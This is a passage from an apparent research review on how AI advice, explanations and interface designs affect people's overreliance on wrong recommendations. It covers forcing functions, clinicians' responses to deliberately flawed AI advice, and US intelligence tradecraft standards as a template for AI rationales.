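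The software can instead ask the operator to find the weak point. Earlier work cited in *Is That Clear?* found that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer could help them recognise flawed claims. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

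People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if questions (p = 0.008), and their workload ratings were no higher. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions, so the paper's claim that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is true only in the sense that they did better than what-if questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

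An adjusted analysis in the same paper makes the result look worse, probably by mistake. In that analysis, assumption questions appear to lower the odds of an accurate review by more than half compared with no questions. But people also appear more accurate on the drafts with errors, which is the opposite of the raw data, and the ranking of the four groups is reversed too. Accurate reviews were probably coded as inaccurate. If so, the analysis is evidence for assumption questions, and they deserve another trial.

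### Making the operator think first

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions and have adapted them to AI advice in three main ways: the operator decides before seeing the advice, waits for it, or has to ask for it. The aim is for people to form their own view before they see the AI's, which can otherwise anchor their judgment.

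Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared all three with ordinary displays in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it. It was right 75% of the time. The ordinary displays showed the advice and explanation immediately, while the waiting design showed them after 30 seconds.

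When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary displays and 27% of the time with the forcing designs, while people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals. Forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

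Overall, people found the ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as with the ordinary displays (56%). Given how often the AI was right, those averages imply that people accepted about 72% of its right advice with the ordinary displays and about 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. By the same rough calculation, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people seem to have become better at judging the advice as well as more cautious.

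The balance is less favourable when the AI is usually right. For the manager who receives 900 right requests and 100 wrong ones, the same shifts would mean 16 fewer wrong approvals and 45 more needless refusals. That is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does at least about three times as much harm as a needless refusal, not counting the time the manager spends thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who scored high. This holds for the full task. When the AI was wrong, the high scorers' success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the low scorers' rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But for finding the ingredient alone, the gains were almost equal, at 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers, so the conclusion is weaker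 than it is usually made to sound.

People who liked and trusted their display more did worse when the AI was wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the most effective designs are the least popular. But average preference ratings differed only slightly, at 3.62 out of 5 for forcing designs and 3.78 for ordinary ones, and the difference was not significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

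Later results are mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. People performed equally well overall whether the advice appeared at once or only on request. When they had to request it, they did so in about a quarter of cases and then tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the advice only after a person had made a conflicting decision did not significantly improve overall performance either.

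*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study with language models in which people had to read the material, highlight it or formulate their own view first, and cites it as evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias (deference to a machine's advice).

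In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, deciding first did not stop the AI's reasoning from making people use their extra information less.

An organisation should therefore save forcing for a small share of requests. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it when it is most likely to change the decision, for instance when the AI is uncertain. A random sample would also be useful, because it would show the employer what operators decide without advice.

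### Room for "I don't know"

An approval screen usually has two buttons, and a manager who can't judge a request still has to press one. A third button, such as "ask a colleague", could help, but people may stop noticing that they need it once the screen shows an answer.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without being requested, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

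The third experiment also measured confidence. It rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some of the people using AI must have given wrong answers where they would have been right without it.

Taking an offered answer is reasonable if there is no penalty for a mistake and you don't know that the AI is bad at film trivia. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, paying people 10 cents for a right answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and paying nothing for declining. With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined only 2% of the time when the AI was available, compared with 21% when it wasn't. Based on the published rates, they lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question with the AI and 1.3 cents without it.

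In these experiments, the researchers tested the effect of brief AI answers but did not compare answers with and without a rationale. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. Still, a third button will probably do little if it appears with the advice. It might work better to ask operators, before showing the advice, whether they could judge the request themselves, as Palod and colleagues asked their participants, and to send requests they can't judge to someone who can. This is untested as a way to route requests.

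The AI can also decline to advise. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), this made people with low perceived expertise less willing to accept the advice it did give, and experts more willing. Acceptance alone does not show whether either group decided better. People may also be more likely to choose no AI when it would act for them than when it would only advise. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), the share who chose no AI adviser rose from 12% when they would consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

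### What each addition does and costs

The best-supported features for the manager's screen are a link to the exact email or file, a plain tone, and a statement of uncertainty only where the software has measured it. The figures below come from different tasks, so they show the direction of each effect better than its size.

| Addition | Overreliance | Underreliance | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
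| Sources beside a bare answer | 78% to 68% | 33% to 27% | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Kim and colleagues |
| Visible contradictions | 83% to 70% | Not tested | No clear change | Kim and colleagues |
| Uncertainty wording matched to the model's probability | Not reported separately; accuracy unchanged | Not reported separately; accuracy unchanged | A few words to read | Steyvers and colleagues |
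| Objections added to a one-sided case | 58% to 47% | 26% to 32% | More to read | Palod and colleagues |
| Questions about assumptions | No clear change from no questions | No clear change | Several questions per task | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Confident tone | Fewer flaws reported, same agreement | Not reported separately | None | Park and colleagues |
| Narrative or persuasive explanation | Higher | Lower | Reading time, perhaps slower decisions | Marusich and colleagues |
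| Deciding first, waiting or asking | 64% to 48% | About 28% to 33% (estimate) | 30 seconds for waiting; otherwise the time to think | Buçinca and colleagues |
| Advice only on request, with a very accurate AI | No clear change | Slightly higher | One key press | Kokje and colleagues |
| Option to say "I don't know" | Rarely used once AI advice is available | Not tested | A colleague's time, if the request goes to one | Marcoccia and colleagues |

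## Showing reasons to clinicians

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray with an AI's help is an operator like the office manager, but has years of training in the task and a patient who may suffer if the advice is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. The results look much better in studies that average over all cases than in those that examine the AI's mistakes separately.

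### What the clinician sees

In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heat map of the regions that most influenced the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. In 37 of them, the explanation was a heat map or a similar scoring of parts of the input. Other systems show comparable past cases, or a slightly altered scan that would have changed the AI's answer. If the AI works from a patient's record, the clinician may see a feature list, which names the entries that counted most. A language model can write out an argument from the symptoms to a diagnosis.

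A heat map shows which regions of an image influenced the AI, but the doctor has to work out why. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean pneumonia, fluid or a flaw in the image. A written explanation names the finding, so the doctor can compare it with the scan, but it may also be easier to believe. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of chest X-rays and found that the written ones led to overreliance.

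The same study found that explanations helped when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation misled people into agreeing. As in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, checking that each statement is true would not catch such an error.

Wrong advice is the critical test of an explanation, because doctors are kept in charge to catch the AI's errors. Even without an explanation, AI advice considerably weakens that safeguard. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions from photographs, before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. The AI labelled one cancer as benign and one benign lesion as cancer, and correct diagnoses of those two lesions fell from 46% to 22% after the doctors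 saw its output. An explanation that protects patients should reduce that drop.

### Two older experiments with planted errors

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how heat maps affect clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician saw written descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

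Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved from there, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations should have revealed the model's bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by most of the amount it had fallen without explanations. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the drop came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

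Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but their data are a little less definite. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The upper end would be nearly two-thirds of the damage, so a useful partial benefit remains possible, but full recovery does not. There is also no sign that the heat maps made clinicians more gullible, since the estimates with explanations were slightly better for both models.

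In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, nearly all psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one, and the top recommendation was wrong in a third of those 12. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

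The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- none
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature list with four items from the patient's history
- relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

| Explanation | Score, right advice | Score, wrong advice | Confidence, wrong advice (1 to 5) |
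|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.60 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.65 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.67 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.57 |

Without a recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357 and rated their confidence at 3.67. With advice, they scored 0.356 overall, while the simulated AI alone would have scored 0.667. Wrong advice lowered their average score to 0.299, and right advice raised it to 0.384, which was not a significant gain.

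Jacobs and colleagues report that wrong advice with a feature list significantly reduced accuracy compared with no advice. Compared with the same wrong advice without an explanation, the feature list lowered the score by only 0.036, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prescribing rules did best of the four when the advice was wrong, as one would expect if they gave clinicians something to check the drug against, but that difference is just as uncertain. None of the explanations changed confidence significantly.

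One result casts some doubt on the data. The fifth of clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. Picking at random from the 24 drugs the experts had scored would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Clinicians who reported greater familiarity were also more confident and less accurate, and they rated the recommendations as more useful. The researchers recruited online over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card, so some of the answers may have been careless.

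Both experiments tested older forms of explanation, heat maps and four-item feature lists, which are very different from the fluent arguments that language models write. They show that those explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but not that explaining the advice made it more dangerous. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI either. Several doctors in that study said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, so the explanations were unlikely to persuade them.

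### When an explanation makes all advice more persuasive

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found that written explanations from a language model had a much clearer effect. In their experiment, 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years made 3,855 paid diagnostic decisions. For each of 15 cases, each student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities, and more accurate students also earned a larger donation for patients.

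The AI was right about 73% of the time. Half of the students saw only its advice, and the other half also saw a clinical reason, like "diagnosis B because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white cell count". Accuracy means the share of points a student finally placed on the correct diagnosis.

The abstract reports that explanations added 4.3 points of accuracy when the AI was right and cost 4.6 points when it was wrong. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *g* the gain on right advice and *h* the harm on wrong advice:

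average effect = (p × g) − ((1 − p) × h)

break-even accuracy = h ÷ (g + h) = 4.6 ÷ 8.9 = 52%

An AI that is right more than about 52% of the time would therefore improve average accuracy by explaining itself. This treats all mistakes as equally costly, and in medicine they seldom are. Suppose that the AI is right 95% of the time and that a mistake caused by wrong advice costs *k* times as much as one avoided by right advice. The benefit disappears when

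k = (0.95 × 4.3) ÷ (0.05 × 4.6) ≈ 18

A ratio of eighteen is high but not absurd. The true ratio could be higher if the explained advice mostly spares patients an unnecessary scan, and its rare errors send home someone who is having a heart attack.

However, the abstract's figures are probably out of date. The paper's results section gives raw averages of 87.4% without explanations and 93.7% with them when the AI was right, and 14.3% without and 9.4% with them when it was wrong. The text reports a gain of 6.0 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.4 points when it was wrong. These two effects are the better figures to use because only they reproduce the paper's stated overall improvement of 3.2 points.

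| | Abstract's figures | Results section's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when the AI is right | +4.3 | +6.0 |
| Effect when the AI is wrong | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Break-even accuracy | 52% | 42% |
| Average effect at 73.4% accuracy | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Cost ratio that cancels the benefit at 73.4% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Cost ratio that cancels the benefit at 95% | 18 | 26 |

The rows for 95% also depend on the assumption that the gain and the harm stay the same as the AI improves. They might change, because doctors will probably follow a better AI more closely whether or not it explains itself.

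Explanations therefore raised average accuracy in this experiment, and on either set of figures they would do so for most systems good enough to use. But they also made the students a worse safeguard against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, students who saw explanations placed 9.4% of their points on the correct diagnosis, about a third less than the 14.3% placed by students who didn't.

The students' overall accuracy was about 71% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations helped by bringing the students closer to copying the AI. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's first choice every time would have scored higher still, at about 73%.

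The paper also estimates how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be, based on how far they changed their minds. Explanations raised that estimate from 83.9% to 88.2% when the AI was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. These similar increases suggest that explanations made students more willing to accept the AI's advice but little or no better at telling when it was right.

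Students who began with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice from the AI had initially put 79.9% of their points on the correct diagnosis. That share fell to 35.7% when the advice came without an explanation and to 21.3% when it came with one, so the advice itself accounted for most of the drop. Students who began with a wrong diagnosis benefited when the AI was right, ending with 88.4% of their points on the correct diagnosis with explanations and 74.6% without.

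Explanations also made the students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by how concentrated the points were, on a scale from 0.2 (spread evenly) to 1 (all on one diagnosis). With explanations, certainty rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. This measure is closely tied to accepting the advice, because moving points to the AI's choice usually concentrates them. A separate question would have given stronger evidence of how sure the students felt.

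Showing probabilities did not prevent the harm. Some students saw one recommended diagnosis, while others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students shown probabilities put 18.2% of their points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4% for those shown a single recommendation. Adding explanations reduced these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%. A doctor may treat "60% B, 30% A" as a reason for caution, but become less cautious after reading an explanation of why it is B.

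Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI is more than 85% confident. They estimate that this would improve average accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining everything, but they only simulated the policy. The estimate is also hard to reproduce. They assume that 45% of cases would pass the threshold and that the AI would be right in 91% of these. If explanations had their usual effects in those cases and none elsewhere, the average gain would be about 2.3 points, less than from explaining everything.

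Explanations improve accuracy on average when the AI is right more than 42% of the time, and in the cases below the threshold it would still be right about 59% of the time. Withholding explanations in those cases would make sense only if a mistake caused by wrong advice did at least about twice as much harm as one avoided by right advice. That is easy to believe of many diagnoses, so the recommendation may well be sound, but a hospital that adopts it should expect to lose some average accuracy in return for better protection against wrong advice.

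### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

Students are still learning, and specialists might read the same text more critically. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms:

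- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed the five likeliest conditions in order, with a short justification for each
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis

The step-by-step text was an explanation of about 190 words that the researchers had asked for, not the raw trace of a modern reasoning model. Radiologists who saw it scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors".

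Their figures for wrong advice do not support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was also wrong, and 30.6% of the time when they saw the standard output with a wrong or inadequate explanation. The reasoning did not change how well the radiologists resisted bad advice, which is a better result than the students'.

Part of the 7.2 points comes from more accurate AI output rather than the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and in 15 with the standard output, and one extra case is worth up to 5 points of a radiologist's score. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations in a regression, the step-by-step group still did better (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the explanation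 had no significant effect, although the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the standard group 89.6%. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The explanation probably helps modestly, mostly by leading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they might otherwise have doubted.

The explanations that worked in Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment assessed every option, and the differential diagnosis is their closest medical equivalent. Radiologists who saw this format scored 9.7 points lower overall than the step-by-step group, possibly because they received worse advice. GPT-4's first choice was right in only 13 of the 20 cases in this format, and in the matched cases the differential group scored highest, at 95.8%. Still, a list in order of likelihood evidently did not prompt these specialists to weigh the options for themselves,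 and many took the first item. When that item was wrong, they followed it 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% of the time if it was not.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) report a more recent experiment with deliberate errors. They gave 21 recommendations written with ChatGPT, 11 of them wrong, to 68 clinicians, 59 of whom were nurses. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They made these errors even though they learned after every decision whether the recommendation had been right, and two of the first six recommendations were wrong.

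The clinicians also rated their trust in each recommendation on a seven-point scale. They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so it cannot show whether seeing reasons would have led them to reject more of the wrong recommendations. An experiment could test this by giving practising doctors a mix of right and deliberately wrong advice from a current language model and showing its reasoning to a random half of the doctors. None of the experiments described here does all of that.

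### What the reviews count

Reviews of this research give different impressions, partly because they address different questions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers the ten studies of trust that its search found. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed research on trust and decisions in imaging. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of all kinds of AI advice to clinicians, 19 of which examined explanations.

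| Review | Effect on trust | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Up in 5 of 10; no effect in 3; mixed in 2 | Not counted |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Up in 24 of 33; mixed in 7; no effect in 1; down in 1 | Better in 23 of 34; mixed in 6; no effect in 4; worse in 1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Up in 4 of 10; no effect in 3; down in 3 | Better in 5 of 13; no effect in 6; worse in 2 |

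Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions in 68% of the studies they counted, while Jackson and colleagues found this in 38% of theirs. Much of the gap may come from the baselines the studies used. Ud Din and colleagues included studies that compared explained AI advice with either unexplained AI advice or no AI at all. When the baseline is no AI, any benefit of the advice itself counts as a benefit of the explanation.

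The review's positive results include a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with the AI's prediction and a heat map. The prediction alone raised accuracy to 87.7%. The heat map added another 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The review's summary does not separate the 34 studies by baseline, so 23 is best treated as an upper limit on the number in which explanations themselves improved decisions. Jackson and colleagues' count of 13 is a better guide, because they asked specifically what explanations added. Thirteen is a small number for a technique that regulators have recommended to protect against AI errors.

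Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, while the median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had ten clinicians. Only eight of its 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and those eight had less encouraging results than the review as a whole. One is the neurosurgeon study. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with heat maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses. In a third, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate.

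The counts of studies that found higher or lower trust are even harder to interpret. Three of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found lower trust with explanations, and in two of these the explanations supported wrong advice, so the decline was desirable. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated every study they found as having at least a moderate risk of bias. One of the five that reported higher trust did not clearly state how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

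Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer, for instance by including cases the AI had misclassified. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to slow clinicians down or set competing explanations against each other, so neither tested an ordinary explanation. Jackson and colleagues likewise describe three studies in which explanations reduced performance when the AI was wrong.

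Ordinary explanations often raise clinicians' trust and sometimes their average accuracy, but there is hardly any evidence that they help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

### Novices and specialists

Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from good advice, and some studies have found that AI advice helps them more. Of the 17 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that compared the benefit of AI advice by expertise, nine found similar benefits for experts and non-experts, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts did. In four out of five studies, experts tended to find AI less helpful or trust it less.

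Explanations may follow the same pattern. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists reviewed X-rays with advice. Annotations on the X-ray made the non-radiologists more accurate (p = 0.042) but had no significant effect on the radiologists (p = 0.12). Those p-values are not far apart, so this is weak evidence that the two groups differ. Neither group became noticeably more confident.

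Expertise should matter most when the AI is wrong, because a specialist is more likely to know the right answer already. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Micocci and colleagues found that general practitioners who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, were better at rejecting the AI's wrong diagnoses. But only 10% of the 50 doctors rejected the wrong diagnoses, so that finding is based on about five people.

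An explanation can reduce this advantage. Khanna and colleagues divided their students into quarters by the accuracy of their first diagnoses. The break-even figures in the table come from the formula above.

| | Least accurate quarter | Most accurate quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of explanations when the AI was right | +5.2 | +4.2 |
| Effect of explanations when the AI was wrong | −2.6 | −10.0 |
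| Break-even accuracy of the AI | 33% | 70% |

With an AI that was right 73% of the time, the best students gained almost nothing on average from explanations and lost much of their ability to resist its mistakes. The paper reports a net loss of 2.0 points for this group, but the effects in the table give a gain of about 0.4 points.

The contrast is partly arithmetic, because when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, the weakest students put only 9.2% of their points on the correct diagnosis and so could not lose 10 percentage points. Explanations reduced that share by 28% for the weakest students and by 39% for the best. In a regression comparing the stronger and weaker halves of the group, the difference in how much explanations hurt when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. Even the best students were not specialists, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues'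 experiment resisted wrong diagnoses about equally well with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Explanations can still do harm when the user is experienced. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. In another, only the experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, perhaps because it takes expertise to use an uncertain AI's reasons.

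Past accuracy on similar cases would be a better basis than self-doubt for choosing which clinicians see explanations, provided that the hospital has enough cases with a known outcome to measure it. In Khanna and colleagues' data, students who were more accurate than average but less certain lost 12.4 points with explanations when the AI was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right.

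## Writing an AI's rationale to the standards of intelligence analysis

Ministers and generals who read intelligence reports are in much the same position as the office manager. They have to act on an analyst's judgment, can't repeat the work behind it and often never see the raw material. American intelligence agencies therefore have written rules, known as analytic tradecraft standards, for how analysts must source, qualify and argue their judgments. These rules are an obvious template for an AI's rationale because they address faults that fluent writing hides well, such as an unstated assumption or an alternative that nobody considered, but it is much less clear whether they lead to better decisions.

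### Why intelligence agencies wrote rules for reasoning

Intelligence officials worried about vague wording long before the rules existed. In 1951, an American estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and one policymaker was unsure what that meant. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, describe how Sherman Kent, often regarded as the founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates how they understood the phrase. Their answers ranged from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to 4 to 1 (80%).

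The rules followed two major intelligence failures. American intelligence agencies did not predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was badly wrong. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, *Better Together*, 2019). According to the Belfer Center (2024), the act required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for checking that finished analysis was timely, objective, politically independent, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft.

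ODNI defined proper tradecraft in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it first issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015. Later amendments to *Analytic Standards* (2015) deal with annual training and the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias. The nine tradecraft standards have kept the same headings.

### What the nine standards require

| Standard | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|
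| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | State how likely the judgment is and how strong its basis is, and explain the causes of doubt |
| Assumptions | Keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Explain what the judgment means for the reader |
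| Argument | Put the main message first, and acknowledge important evidence on both sides |
| Consistency | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it doesn't |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows, in terms clear enough to check |
| Visuals | Use a table, map or chart where it is clearer than prose |

The accuracy standard for intelligence analysis bars analysts from avoiding a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI that hedges its answer to every request would break this standard, and so would one that never hedges.

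Several of the standards also require analysts to name indicators, which are future findings that would change the judgment. AI rationales usually argue only for the recommendation and leave indicators out. An indicator could be very useful to someone who knows something the AI doesn't. If the agent wrote "this would be wrong if the accountant had changed jobs", the manager who knew about the move would recognize the problem without further prompting.

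For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Main term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

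Directive 203 separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence. Confidence is the strength of the evidence and logic behind that estimate, not how sure the analyst feels. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst with a single doubtful report may judge an attack very likely, but with low confidence.

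An intelligence analyst must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is almost impossible, when the analyst meant that good evidence put the chance at perhaps 40%. Language models regularly write sentences such as "I am highly confident that this is the right file", which give neither the probability nor the strength of the evidence.

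### Rules for sources, and for AI as a source

A companion rule, ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The note should lead to the most original usable source. Analysts also write source descriptors, short comments on matters such as a source's age, its possible bias and the chance that it is meant to deceive. For complex reports, ODNI strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and where they conflict.

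Much of this also applies to an AI agent. The most original source for the accountant's request is the email, not the agent's notes about it. Analysts may not list background references merely to show how widely they searched, a rule that would stop an agent from writing "I reviewed 43 files". They must also keep a record, usually for at least a year, of any cited source that might change or disappear. An agent that recommends a supplier because of a price on a website should save the page.

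ODNI has since issued rules for analysis that uses AI. Federal News Network reported that a supplementary standard, signed in December 2024, explains how analysts should cite AI-generated material. According to Pangea Research, a website about intelligence from public sources, the citation must let a reader judge what the tool contributed, so it needs details such as the model version and the prompt. The prompt matters because the same model can summarize the same reports differently if someone words the request differently.

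ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, keeps staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings, and agencies must normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive. Where relevant, agencies must also design AI systems so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206. The duties in those two directives fall on the analyst, and Directive 505 does not specify what reasoning an AI system must display. But an analyst can't describe the quality of sources the system doesn't show, so in practice it has to show at least its sources.

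### Whether reviewers agree on what meets the standards

An organisation that applies these standards to an AI's rationales will need people to check the rationales. Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people give the same report the same score. They recruited 15 raters who had marked essays and who held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, each rater scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a lightly adapted version of ODNI's scoring guide. The researchers left out the consistency standard because there were no earlier judgments on the problems to compare the reports with.

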